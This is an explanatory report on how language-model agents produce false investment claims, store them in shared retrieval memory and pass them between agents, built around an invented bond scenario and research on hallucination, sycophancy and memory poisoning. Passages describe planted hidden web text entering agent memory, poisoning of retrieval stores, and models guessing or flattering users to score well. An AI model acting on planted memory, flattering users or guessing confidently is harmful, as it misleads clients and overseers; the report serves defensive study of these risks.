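# False investment claims in language-model agents: how they arise, persist in retrieval stores and spread from agent to agent

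## What is the problem, and what are the parts of the system?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can write a confident sentence about an investment that does not exist. The sentence may have little effect if its only reader is a sceptical person. But firms also connect language models to one another and to shared stores of notes and documents, where the sentence can remain after the conversation ends. Days later, another model may retrieve it, treat it as fact, and base advice or a trade on it.

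### The Corvane bond

Suppose an investment firm runs four agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. A research agent looks for safe income investments and writes a note that the Corvane bond pays 9% a year and has a state guarantee. It saves the note in a store that all four agents can search. Some days later, an adviser agent is writing a letter to a retired client who wants income without risk. It finds the note in the store and recommends the bond. A risk-checking agent looks up the bond in the same store, finds the claimed guarantee and approves the letter. A trading agent also finds the note and prepares an order.

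The Corvane bond, the firm, the agents and the guarantee are all invented, and the example is not based on a real incident. Little has to go wrong in it. Only the research agent made anything up. The other three did roughly what their designers wanted, which was to look for written support before acting, and they found some.

### What the system is made of

Each of the four agents uses a language model. The model writes its answer a fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, without looking the bond up in a register of securities. This sometimes produces a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Both the model's training and the wording of the question contribute to hallucinations. Readers can't tell from the text alone that a hallucinated figure of 9% is wrong, because it looks the same as a correct figure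 of 4% would.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools, stored memory or messages to other agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from an organisation that publishes software security guidance, lists planning, memory and tool use among an agent's typical capabilities. An agent with access to a brokerage account can order the Corvane bond instead of only recommending it, as a chatbot would.

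An agent's short-term memory lasts for a session, and its long-term memory persists afterwards. The research agent's note goes into long-term memory. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) lists what agents store there: conversation histories, retrieved documents, memory buffers, reflections, and summaries for reuse in later turns. The model wrote much of this material itself, so an agent that consults its memory is often reading its own earlier writing.

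Agents read from such collections by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software searches a collection of texts, picks the best matches for the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The collection, called the retrieval store, may hold company documents, saved memories or web pages. It is a shared store if several agents read it and at least some can write to it. RAG is popular because it lets a model answer from documents rather than from what it learned in training. But the search ranks texts by how well they fit the question, and the Corvane note closely fits a question about safe income.

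Agents can also pass claims along in messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that interact by communicating directly or by modifying an environment they share. A shared store is such an environment, so the research agent can influence the trading agent without sending it a message. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds another route, the data that agents pass to tools, such as the bond's name when the adviser agent types it into an order form.

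Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also argue that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. The risk-checking agent illustrates this. It might never approve a bad bond in a test where the store holds only accurate documents.

### What the reader of a note receives

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, reduce a shared store to three operations, and their notation makes it easier to follow a false claim. Let $S_t$ be the contents of the store at step $t$. A user $u_t$ makes a request $x_t$, and the agent produces an output $y_t$ and perhaps takes actions $a_t$. A write operation $W$ then updates the store:

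$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

At some later step $t'$, a read operation $R$ picks out the part of the store that bears on a new request. The agent function $f$ turns the request and the retrieved text $z_{t'}$ into a new output and new actions:

$$z_{t'} = R(S_{t'}, u_{t'}, x_{t'}), \qquad (y_{t'}, a_{t'}) = f(u_{t'}, x_{t'}, z_{t'})$$

Yang and colleagues consider one agent that serves many users, but their scheme also applies to four agents. The research note is $y_t$, and $W$ puts it in the store. The adviser agent's search, $R$, returns the note inside $z_{t'}$, and the letter to the client is $y_{t'}$. If the adviser agent then saves its letter, $W$ runs again and the store holds the claim twice. Write-back means saving an accepted claim in this way.

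The inputs to $f$ are the user, the request and the retrieved text. They do not include who wrote the text, what source it came from or who has changed it since. A record of these facts is the note's provenance, and $f$ can use it only if $W$ stored it and $R$ returns it with the note.

### An honest error or a deliberate plant

In the example so far, the research agent hallucinated the Corvane bond and saved its own hallucination to the store. This is self-contamination, and it needs no attacker. The same sentence could also enter the store if a fraudster published a prospectus for the bond on a website and the research agent found the page and summarised it accurately. This would be poisoning, the deliberate placing of false or manipulative text where agents will retrieve it. Nothing would change for the adviser agent, because $z_{t'}$ would be the same string of words.

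The adviser agent may not check the note. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security evaluation that planted risks in agents' persistent memory, found that many agents appear to trust retrieved memory rather than check it again. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) counts this unexamined reliance on memory as a distinct kind of hallucination. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that among groups of agents, corrupt content can spread through a shared memory faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts what the memory holds.

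Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, study how the problem arises without an attacker. In their example, a text gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated, the agent writes 2015 in its memory, and every later step that needs the date uses 2015. Better search does not fix this, since "any retriever that does its job propagates the contamination". To measure the damage, they used 200 short synthetic texts to build a memory in which half the facts were false, and then put questions to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Its answers scored 0.474 on F1, a measure of agreement with the correct answers that runs from 0 to 1. With a filter that kept out nearly all the false facts, the score was 0.840. None of the texts concerned finance, and Zhang and Li planted the errors themselves to know exactly which facts were false. Their figures therefore measure how much false memories reduce the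 accuracy of answers, not how often an agent produces such memories unaided.

Errors can also enter when an agent saves information. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory software, tests how well the software extracts and updates memories separately from how well it answers questions, and found persistent weaknesses in all three. So the research agent could read a correct page about a real bond at 3.9% and still save 9% to its memory.

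The best-known case of an agent misled by its own notes outside a purpose-built test comes from a video game. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers a set-up by the independent developer Joel Zhang in which the model played Pokémon while keeping a running list of goals and a summary. Misinformation about the game got into both without anyone planting it, and undoing it could take a very long time. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes the feedback loop in a store that an agent both writes and reads, where the agent's new entries were right about as often as the entries it had read allowed.

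Stored information can be misleading even when nobody lied and no model hallucinated. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the convention. Another user, who means the calendar year, then gets a wrong count of patients and no warning. With GPT-4o as the model, stored conventions like this one changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset (two of clinical records, one from a Slack workspace). The rates are high partly because the researchers paired each convention with related tasks and kept only tasks that the agent had got right without it, so they are not an estimate for an ordinary office. But the same kind of error could easily occur with an investment claim if a manager asks the research agent to *assume*, for a training exercise, a state-backed bond at 9%, and the saved note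 leaves out the word "assume".

Self-contamination and poisoning still differ in how the false claim is promoted and which defences work against it. A fraudster can word the prospectus so that searches find it, post it ten times and cite a regulator that does not exist, whereas nobody does this for a hallucination. A rule that keeps outsiders from writing to the store may stop a fraudster, but it does not stop the research agent from storing a hallucination, because the agent is allowed to write there.

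*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for groups. It starts from the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. This can happen in human groups without anyone intending it, whereas the false claims in the study come from "fabricators", which promote them through messages and articles on a simulated web. Findings about planted claims can also apply to unintentional errors, but only to what happens after a claim enters circulation, and only if the planted claim is no more persuasive than a hallucination would have been.

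### What counts as a false belief

In this report, an agent has a false belief when it reports a false claim as true or acts on it, whether or not it has any inner experience of believing. The adviser agent has a false belief when it writes to the client that the bond pays 9%. The trading agent has one when it places the order, even if it never writes about the bond. An agent that retrieves the note and reports that it could find no issuer does not have one, although the false claim was in its input.

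A definition by behaviour also makes it possible to ask where a false belief came from. Yang and colleagues run the same later request twice, once with the store as it was before the suspect entry and once with the entry added:

$$(y^-, a^-) = f(u, x, R(S_t, u, x)), \qquad (y^+, a^+) = f(u, x, R(S_t^+, u, x))$$

Here $S_t^+$ is the store with the extra entry. If the adviser agent recommends the Corvane bond only in the run with the note, the note is the likely cause. If it recommends the bond in both runs, the recommendation comes from the model itself or from another entry. Outputs vary from run to run, so one comparison is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues ran three trials for each pairing.

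### The names that security guidance uses

Security specialists have named most of these problems, but they tend to classify them by what the attacker does rather than by what happens to the claim. OWASP lists three threats relevant to the Corvane story. Memory poisoning (T1 in its numbering) means introducing malicious or false data into an agent's short-term or long-term memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker corrupts the refund policies in a memory that several customer-service agents consult. Agent communication poisoning (T12) means manipulating the channels between agents to spread false information. Cascading hallucination attacks (T5) spread plausible falsehoods through connected systems and disrupt their decisions.

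T5's heading contains the word "attacks", but OWASP explains cascading hallucinations without any attacker. An agent generates something inaccurate, and its memory, its tools or other agents reinforce it. In OWASP's illustration, one agent misinterprets an anomalous transaction as legitimate, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. A hallucinated Corvane bond fits this explanation, but it doesn't fit the four scenarios listed under T5, because an attacker supplies the falsehood in all of them. In one, the attacker feeds false exchange rates to agents that trade currencies.

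In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt raised a related objection in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They were criticizing a companion document, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies the list of threats to multi-agent systems. They argue that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events and only partly covers the risk that they spread. They propose a threat class called "Hallucinated Inference" for confidently incorrect outputs that propagate. In their example, an executor, the agent that carries out a plan, hallucinates a software function, and a verifier accepts it because of prior trust.

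The December 2025 version of OWASP's main threat list describes misinformation that grows as agents pass it to one another, so this criticism would go too far if applied to OWASP's work in general. The proposal adds a category that treats honest mistakes as the standard case rather than as secondary to attacks.

OWASP's newer ranking, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), lists ten risks, including Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) and Cascading Failures (ASI08). Hallucination no longer has its own entry. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI08 as errors in one agent that propagate across connected workflows. That description covers mistakes as well as attacks, so self-contamination fits best under ASI08. A firm that finds the Corvane note in its store may not know at first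 whether the problem is ASI06 or ASI08, because the note's wording is the same in both cases.

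## Why do language models state false things about investments with confidence?

The Corvane story began when the research agent wrote down a yield and a guarantee that it had not found anywhere. The most developed explanation of such errors is statistical, based on what a model can learn from text and what developers reward it for afterwards. Questions about money add further difficulties.

### Facts that appear once or never

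In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask what errors to expect from a model whose training text contains no falsehoods. They begin with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model fits a probability distribution to a huge body of text. A model that has seen enough text learns the patterns of spelling and rarely misspells a word, but it can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. When the researchers asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

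Their proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that writes can also serve as a judge: look up the probability it gives to a statement, and call the statement valid if that probability exceeds a threshold. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible false ones, with the threshold at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training distribution and half random false ones, and let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). If $\text{err}$ is the share of false statements in what the model writes, then

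$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

If the judge can do no better than toss a coin, it misjudges half the mixture. The first term is then 1, so nearly everything the model writes on the subject may be false. The second term is small when a question has many plausible wrong answers for each right one, as questions about dates or bond yields do. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the model's probability for statements above the threshold and their probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its fit just by rescaling its probabilities.

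For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues get a bound that depends on how often facts appear in training. They define the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, as the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

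where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays, $K$ is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples, the two fractions subtract about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time.

The share of facts seen only once in training helps predict errors about facts never seen. This prediction relies on an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appeared only once, the chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly one in five. A calibrated pretrained model answers questions about such unseen items as readily as the training text would, but it has nothing to base the answer on.

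Facts about securities probably vary a great deal in how often they appear in print. Thousands of articles may repeat a giant company's revenue, while the interest rate on a small town's bond may appear in one prospectus. The Corvane bond is a harder case because it does not exist. In the theorem, every question has one right answer besides "I don't know", but no yield would be right for this bond.

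The closest experiment comes from microbiology. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on classifying 200 bacterial species whose names the researchers had made up. The prompt allowed the answer "NA", but the models assigned a made-up species to a real group in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. The rate was 0.5% for gpt-5-nano and 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, a small open model. So whether an agent describes a bond that does not exist could depend heavily on which model it uses.

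The statistical account has gaps, and its proponents point out one of them in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper. Books and articles are mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are a well-known kind of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

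Another gap is in how the theory defines a fact. The singleton result comes from an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that this framework counts any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents as a "fact". By that definition, the claims in a fraudulent prospectus in the training text would be facts, and a correct statement about a bond issued yesterday would be a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming error-free training text. They expect real text, which contains errors, to produce more hallucinations than their bounds require.

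Hallucination is still avoidable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense, but that would not matter to someone asking about a bond.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations survive this stage because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

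Suppose a model has a best guess about an obscure bond's yield, with a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error costs $L$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

If a correct answer scores 1 point and errors carry no penalty, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3. If an error loses 3 points, the expected score is $0.3 - 0.7\times 3 = -1.8$. Abstaining scores 0 in both cases. Guessing beats abstaining only if the chance of being right, $p$, is greater than $L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the number of points lost for an error.

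| Cost of an error | Average score for a 30% guess | Score for "I don't know" | Guess only if more confident than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper at one point pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.)

Most tests use the top row. A retired client's question about a state guarantee belongs in one of the lower rows, because a false "yes" could cost the client far more than an unhelpful reply.

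OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first by accuracy. But if a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and an abstention earned 0, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56. The newer model is much safer, though a program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than both, with an average of 0.

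In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether marking by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The remedy lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when each error lost a point, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers stated the marking scheme in the question, the remedy improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried.

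Guessing certainly raises a model's expected score on tests that don't penalize wrong answers, but it is harder to establish how much this contributes to false claims. The experiment changed the instructions and the marking but not the models' training, so it can't show how much of their guessing comes from a history of tests that reward it. OpenAI also released a model that abstains on half of SimpleQA, with a loss of two points of accuracy, so developers can resist the pressure to favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident an answer has to be.

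Giving the model a search tool helps, but it still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing conclusive, because the usual marking scores a guess better than "I don't know". The research agent would be in that position if it looked for a safe bond paying 9% and found none.

### What financial questions add

Many financial facts change after a model's training ends. Raconteur reports that Claude was asked for the safest way for a beginner to invest in cryptocurrency in 2026 and wrongly stated that the exchange Binance was registered with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. Binance had to stop regulated activities in the UK in 2021. Other models were more careful about Binance. Claude's error resembles the Corvane guarantee, because in both cases the model supplied an official status that would reassure a cautious person.

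Live search should help most with facts of this kind, and there is some evidence that it does. *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and a product called SuperInvesting on more than 95 questions from equity research. Perplexity, which searches live sources, did well on questions that needed recent data. SuperInvesting had the lowest hallucination rate and averaged 8.96 out of 10 for factual accuracy. But the paper's subtitle names SuperInvesting, so the ranking needs confirmation from someone with no stake in the product.

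In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models without search on 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States, including thinly documented ones, from 1980 to 2022. They counted a figure within 10% of the truth as correct and any other figure as a hallucination, and recorded replies without a figure separately. Llama-3-70B-Chat was right about 54.17% of companies for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995, although the filings for both years were public.

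The answers also varied with company size. For the four models that answered the full set, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a correct figure by between 2.5 and 3.6, which fits the account of rare facts. But it also multiplied the odds of a *false* figure by between 1.1 and 1.8. The models were evidently more likely to give a figure, right or wrong, for a company that appeared in their training data than for an obscure one.

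A model that has little information about an obscure security is less likely to be right about it, but may also be more likely to decline to answer. The worst case could be an obscure or non-existent security with a familiar-sounding name. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3, all from 2024, and newer models may differ in when they decline.

Names and tickers can also mislead a model. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it was most commonly the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The model invented this fund, whose initials don't match PGGB, although the user had not mentioned investing. It may have done so because four capital letters look like a ticker, but the other two chatbots gave wrong answers of quite different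 kinds. A single prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Models also make arithmetic errors. In a 12-question test of four early 2025 chatbots, described by VICE, Grok 3 Beta added $3,700 and $200 and got $4,900. ChatGPT-4o did best, scoring 5 out of 12. Models can also misread figures in a document they have been given. *Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing AI hallucinated while analysing Gap and Lululemon earnings reports in a product demonstration.

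Fortune (2023) reported a larger test by the company Patronus, which gave models a searchable database of company filings. In one set-up, Meta's Llama 2 answered 70% of the questions wrongly, gave no answer to 11% and got 19% right. Llama 2 is now very old, so its score doesn't indicate how current models would perform. The test still shows that a system can answer wrongly even when the filings are in its retrieval store.

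*Fin-RATE* (2026), a newer benchmark built on filings with the US securities regulator, sorts such errors into types, including fabricated numbers, fabricated company attributes, and comparisons or trends that the evidence does not support. In the Corvane note, the 9% would be a numeric hallucination and the state guarantee an attribute hallucination. Under the benchmark's instructions, a statement counts as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer. Invented details that the reference answer does not cover would therefore go uncounted, and a made-up guarantee could easily be one of them.

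Calculations also go wrong when a number is missing and the model invents one. The software vendor JurisTech (2026) tested how eight models handle missing numbers, using a neutral prompt and a "truthful" one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated "very good" with both. With the truthful prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 went from "bad" to "fair" and GPT-5.4 from "fair" to "very good", while GPT-5.5 fell from "very good" to "good". The weakest models calculated from invented inputs, an error that checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal.

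### Users who want a tip confirmed

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) reviews research in which models agreed with a user's false claim even though they answered correctly when asked in another way. It also reviews work in which people trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. When a client writes "I hear the Corvane bond is state-backed, so it must be safe?", the client has already supplied the false claim, so the model can repeat it simply by agreeing.

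*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on financial tasks. When a user objected to a correct answer, performance fell only a little or moderately, less than earlier work in other fields would suggest. But most of the models failed when the input included information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer.

So a line in the client's file may be a greater hazard for the adviser agent than an argumentative client. A stored profile entry such as "prefers guaranteed income above 8%" looks like ordinary background, which an agent is supposed to take into account. Consumer Reports addresses this in a draft principle, under which financial AI products should not give more favourable projections or recommendations to users who express optimism or strong prior beliefs.

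Sycophantic advice can still be better than no advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made people's choices more accurate on average where a correct answer existed. It also brought different people's choices closer together, though a more sycophantic version of the model weakened this effect. People also became more confident in their choices, which is a problem when the advice is wrong, as with the Corvane bond. Sycophancy may do more harm in areas closer to people's identity, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment tested only humans, so the result may not hold for an agent that reads another agent's note.

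### How often are financial answers wrong?

The most widely reported figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September by the British firm Saturn. Saturn asked 18 popular models 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings, five times each, and found mistakes in 57% of answers on average. It assessed more than 10,000 responses and excluded one retired model from the 57% average. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) also lists Grok.

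On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures, the failure rate was 88%, and some models failed on 99% of them. Even on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, only 54% of answers passed. The results for individual models that Randall gives are these:

| Model | Free or paid | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), best overall | Paid | 39% (67% on hard questions) |
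| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), best free model | Free | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, worst free model | Free | 82% |
| Average of paid models | Paid | 49% |
| Average of free models | Free | 63% |

Answers often failed because they were incomplete rather than false. Saturn passed an answer only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that the markers required. Of the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Fabricated rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and out-of-date rules for 2.3%.

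If those shares apply to the headline figure, about 32% of all answers failed because something was missing, and about 3.5% because the model had invented a rule. The share of answers that contain a false statement is probably well above 3.5%, because more than a third of the failures are in categories that Randall does not list, which presumably include wrong figures.

Some of the errors could have been expensive. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score.

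Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to financial advisers and serves more than 750 advice firms, which benefit if the public distrusts free chatbots. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but Saturn also chose the questions and the strict marking. The 57% failure rate is hard to interpret without a score for human advisers under the same rules. The study is good evidence that current chatbots leave out important information and sometimes invent rules. It did not test whether they invent securities, so it gives no error rate for claims like the one about the Corvane bond.

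### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: for instance, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Pretrained models are often close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards preferred answers. Models can become less calibrated during this training, and customers use the model that results from it.

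In the 2026 experiment on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues told each of the four models the penalty for a wrong answer. A model with well-calibrated confidence would have answered only when its expected score from answering was positive. The models did abstain more as the penalty rose, but at 3 or 9 points per error, all four had negative average scores without the remedy. A negative score at 3 points means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. The models' confidence therefore carried some information, but it was too high when the penalties were large.

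Tone carries less information still. Saturn found that wrong answers came in the same fluent, authoritative style as right ones, Randall reports.

Newer models do better on several of these measures. In the clearest case, SimpleQA errors fell from 75% to 26% between two OpenAI models. GPT-5 also rejected 97.5% of the made-up bacteria. A researcher quoted by Stanford GSB, whose team studied models' investment advice, says the models "have gotten better", though the wording of the question still matters a great deal. MIT Sloan describes a study of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in which more structured prompts improved the advice, but the models still rebalanced portfolios too little. Both studies assessed the quality of advice and did not count false statements, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

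Better calibration would help a group of agents only if the confidence were stored with the claim. Suppose the research agent's model gave the 9% yield a 30% chance of being right. If the note records the yield but not the 30%, the adviser agent cannot recover that probability.

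## How does a false claim get into a retrieval store and come back out?

The research agent's note about the Corvane bond is now one of thousands of texts in the shared store. It can mislead the adviser agent only if a search returns it.

### How a search picks its results

Most systems first split documents into passages of a few hundred words, because whole documents would fill up the model's input. Splitting can separate a statement from its qualification. For example, a search may return the yield from page one of a prospectus without the warning about it on page three.

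Next, an encoder, a neural network that represents text as numbers, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers or more. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of planted texts, describe the rest of the procedure. The software turns the question into a vector too, gives every passage a score for its similarity to the question, and passes the $k$ highest-scoring passages to the model. A common score is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the question's vector $\mathbf{q}$ and the passage's vector $\mathbf{t}$:

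$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\sum_j q_j t_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. The score does not depend on whether the passage is true. "The Corvane bond has a state guarantee" and "The Corvane bond has no state guarantee" differ by one word and would probably get similar scores.

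Keyword search is older and still common. Some systems use both methods, including the agent attacked in *MemoryGraft* (2025), whose memory has a vector index and a keyword index called BM25. BM25 gives more weight to rare words. If $n$ of the $N$ texts in a store contain a word, a usual version of the weight is

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

In a store of 10,000 texts, keyword search gives a weight of 0.92 to a word that appears in 4,000 of them, as "bond" might, and 8.80 to a word that appears in only one, as "Corvane" would. An invented name is nearly always rare, so keyword search finds it easily.

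The number of passages returned, $k$, is usually small, and ranged from three to ten in several of the experiments below. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the software returns $k$ passages even when none fits the question well.

### When only the false text fits

Suppose the adviser agent searches for "Is the Corvane bond safe, and what does it pay?" with $k$ set to 3. The scores here are invented:

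| Passage in the store | Score | Passed to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent's note: the Corvane bond pays 9% and has a state guarantee | 0.91 | Yes |
| Fact sheet for a real state bond that pays 3.9% | 0.64 | Yes |
| Explanation of how state guarantees work | 0.58 | Yes |
| News report on bond yields | 0.52 | No |
| The firm's travel policy | 0.07 | No |

The false passage is the only one about the Corvane bond, so it ranks first. The other two are accurate, but they don't contradict it. The explanation of state guarantees may make matters worse, since it gives the model a reason why a guaranteed bond would be safe.

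The result would be different if the research agent had made the same mistake about the real state bond. Its note would be ranked against the fact sheet and perhaps a prospectus and several news reports, all giving 3.9%. The note might still reach the top three, but the model would also receive sources that contradict it.

A data void is a subject on which a search can find little or nothing reliable. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in May 2018. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. The fuller *Data Voids* report (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) describes how manipulators exploit these gaps in search engines to expose people to problematic content.

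A store can hold ten thousand accurate texts about bonds and still be a data void for questions about one bond. A void is especially likely to last when the investment doesn't exist. Issuers publish facts about their own bonds, and journalists write about bonds that people trade, but hardly anyone has a reason to write "there is no Corvane bond" until somebody has lost money on it.

### How text enters a store

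Text reaches a store by several routes. An employee can upload a prospectus, a tool such as a market-data service can return a wrong figure, and a client can mention a tip in conversation. The agent can also save its own notes, as the research agent did, or material from a web page, which may include text hidden from human visitors. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text names a fake company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact, and a month later it recommends the company to a user whose flight has been cancelled. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that with such a delay, checking any single exchange cannot reveal both the planting and the harm.

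Reading a text is not enough to store it, however. Something has to make the agent save it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels by what triggers the saving and what determines the wording. The Corvane examples are additions:

| Write channel | What triggers it | What determines the wording | How the Corvane claim could enter |
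|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request | A client asks the agent to remember that the bond is state-backed |
| Standing policy | Any text that seems to fit a general rule, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgment | The agent reads a prospectus and decides that the 9% yield is worth keeping |
| Compaction | A conversation that has grown too long, or the end of a session | The model's summary | The summary keeps the yield and leaves out a doubt about the issuer |
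| Experience turned into procedure | A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgment | A letter recommending the bond becomes a template |

Dash and colleagues study attackers, but false claims can also enter through every channel without one. In three of the four channels, the model selects what to write, so a vague rule about what is "relevant" can easily let in a false claim that is stated confidently.

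Researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to measure how often planted text gets into an agent's memory and affects later answers. In each case, an agent did an ordinary task, such as reading a file or an email, with text planted in the material. A second model then checked whether the planted content was in the agent's memory. If it was, the researchers opened a new session, asked a related question and checked whether the answer reflected that content. They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

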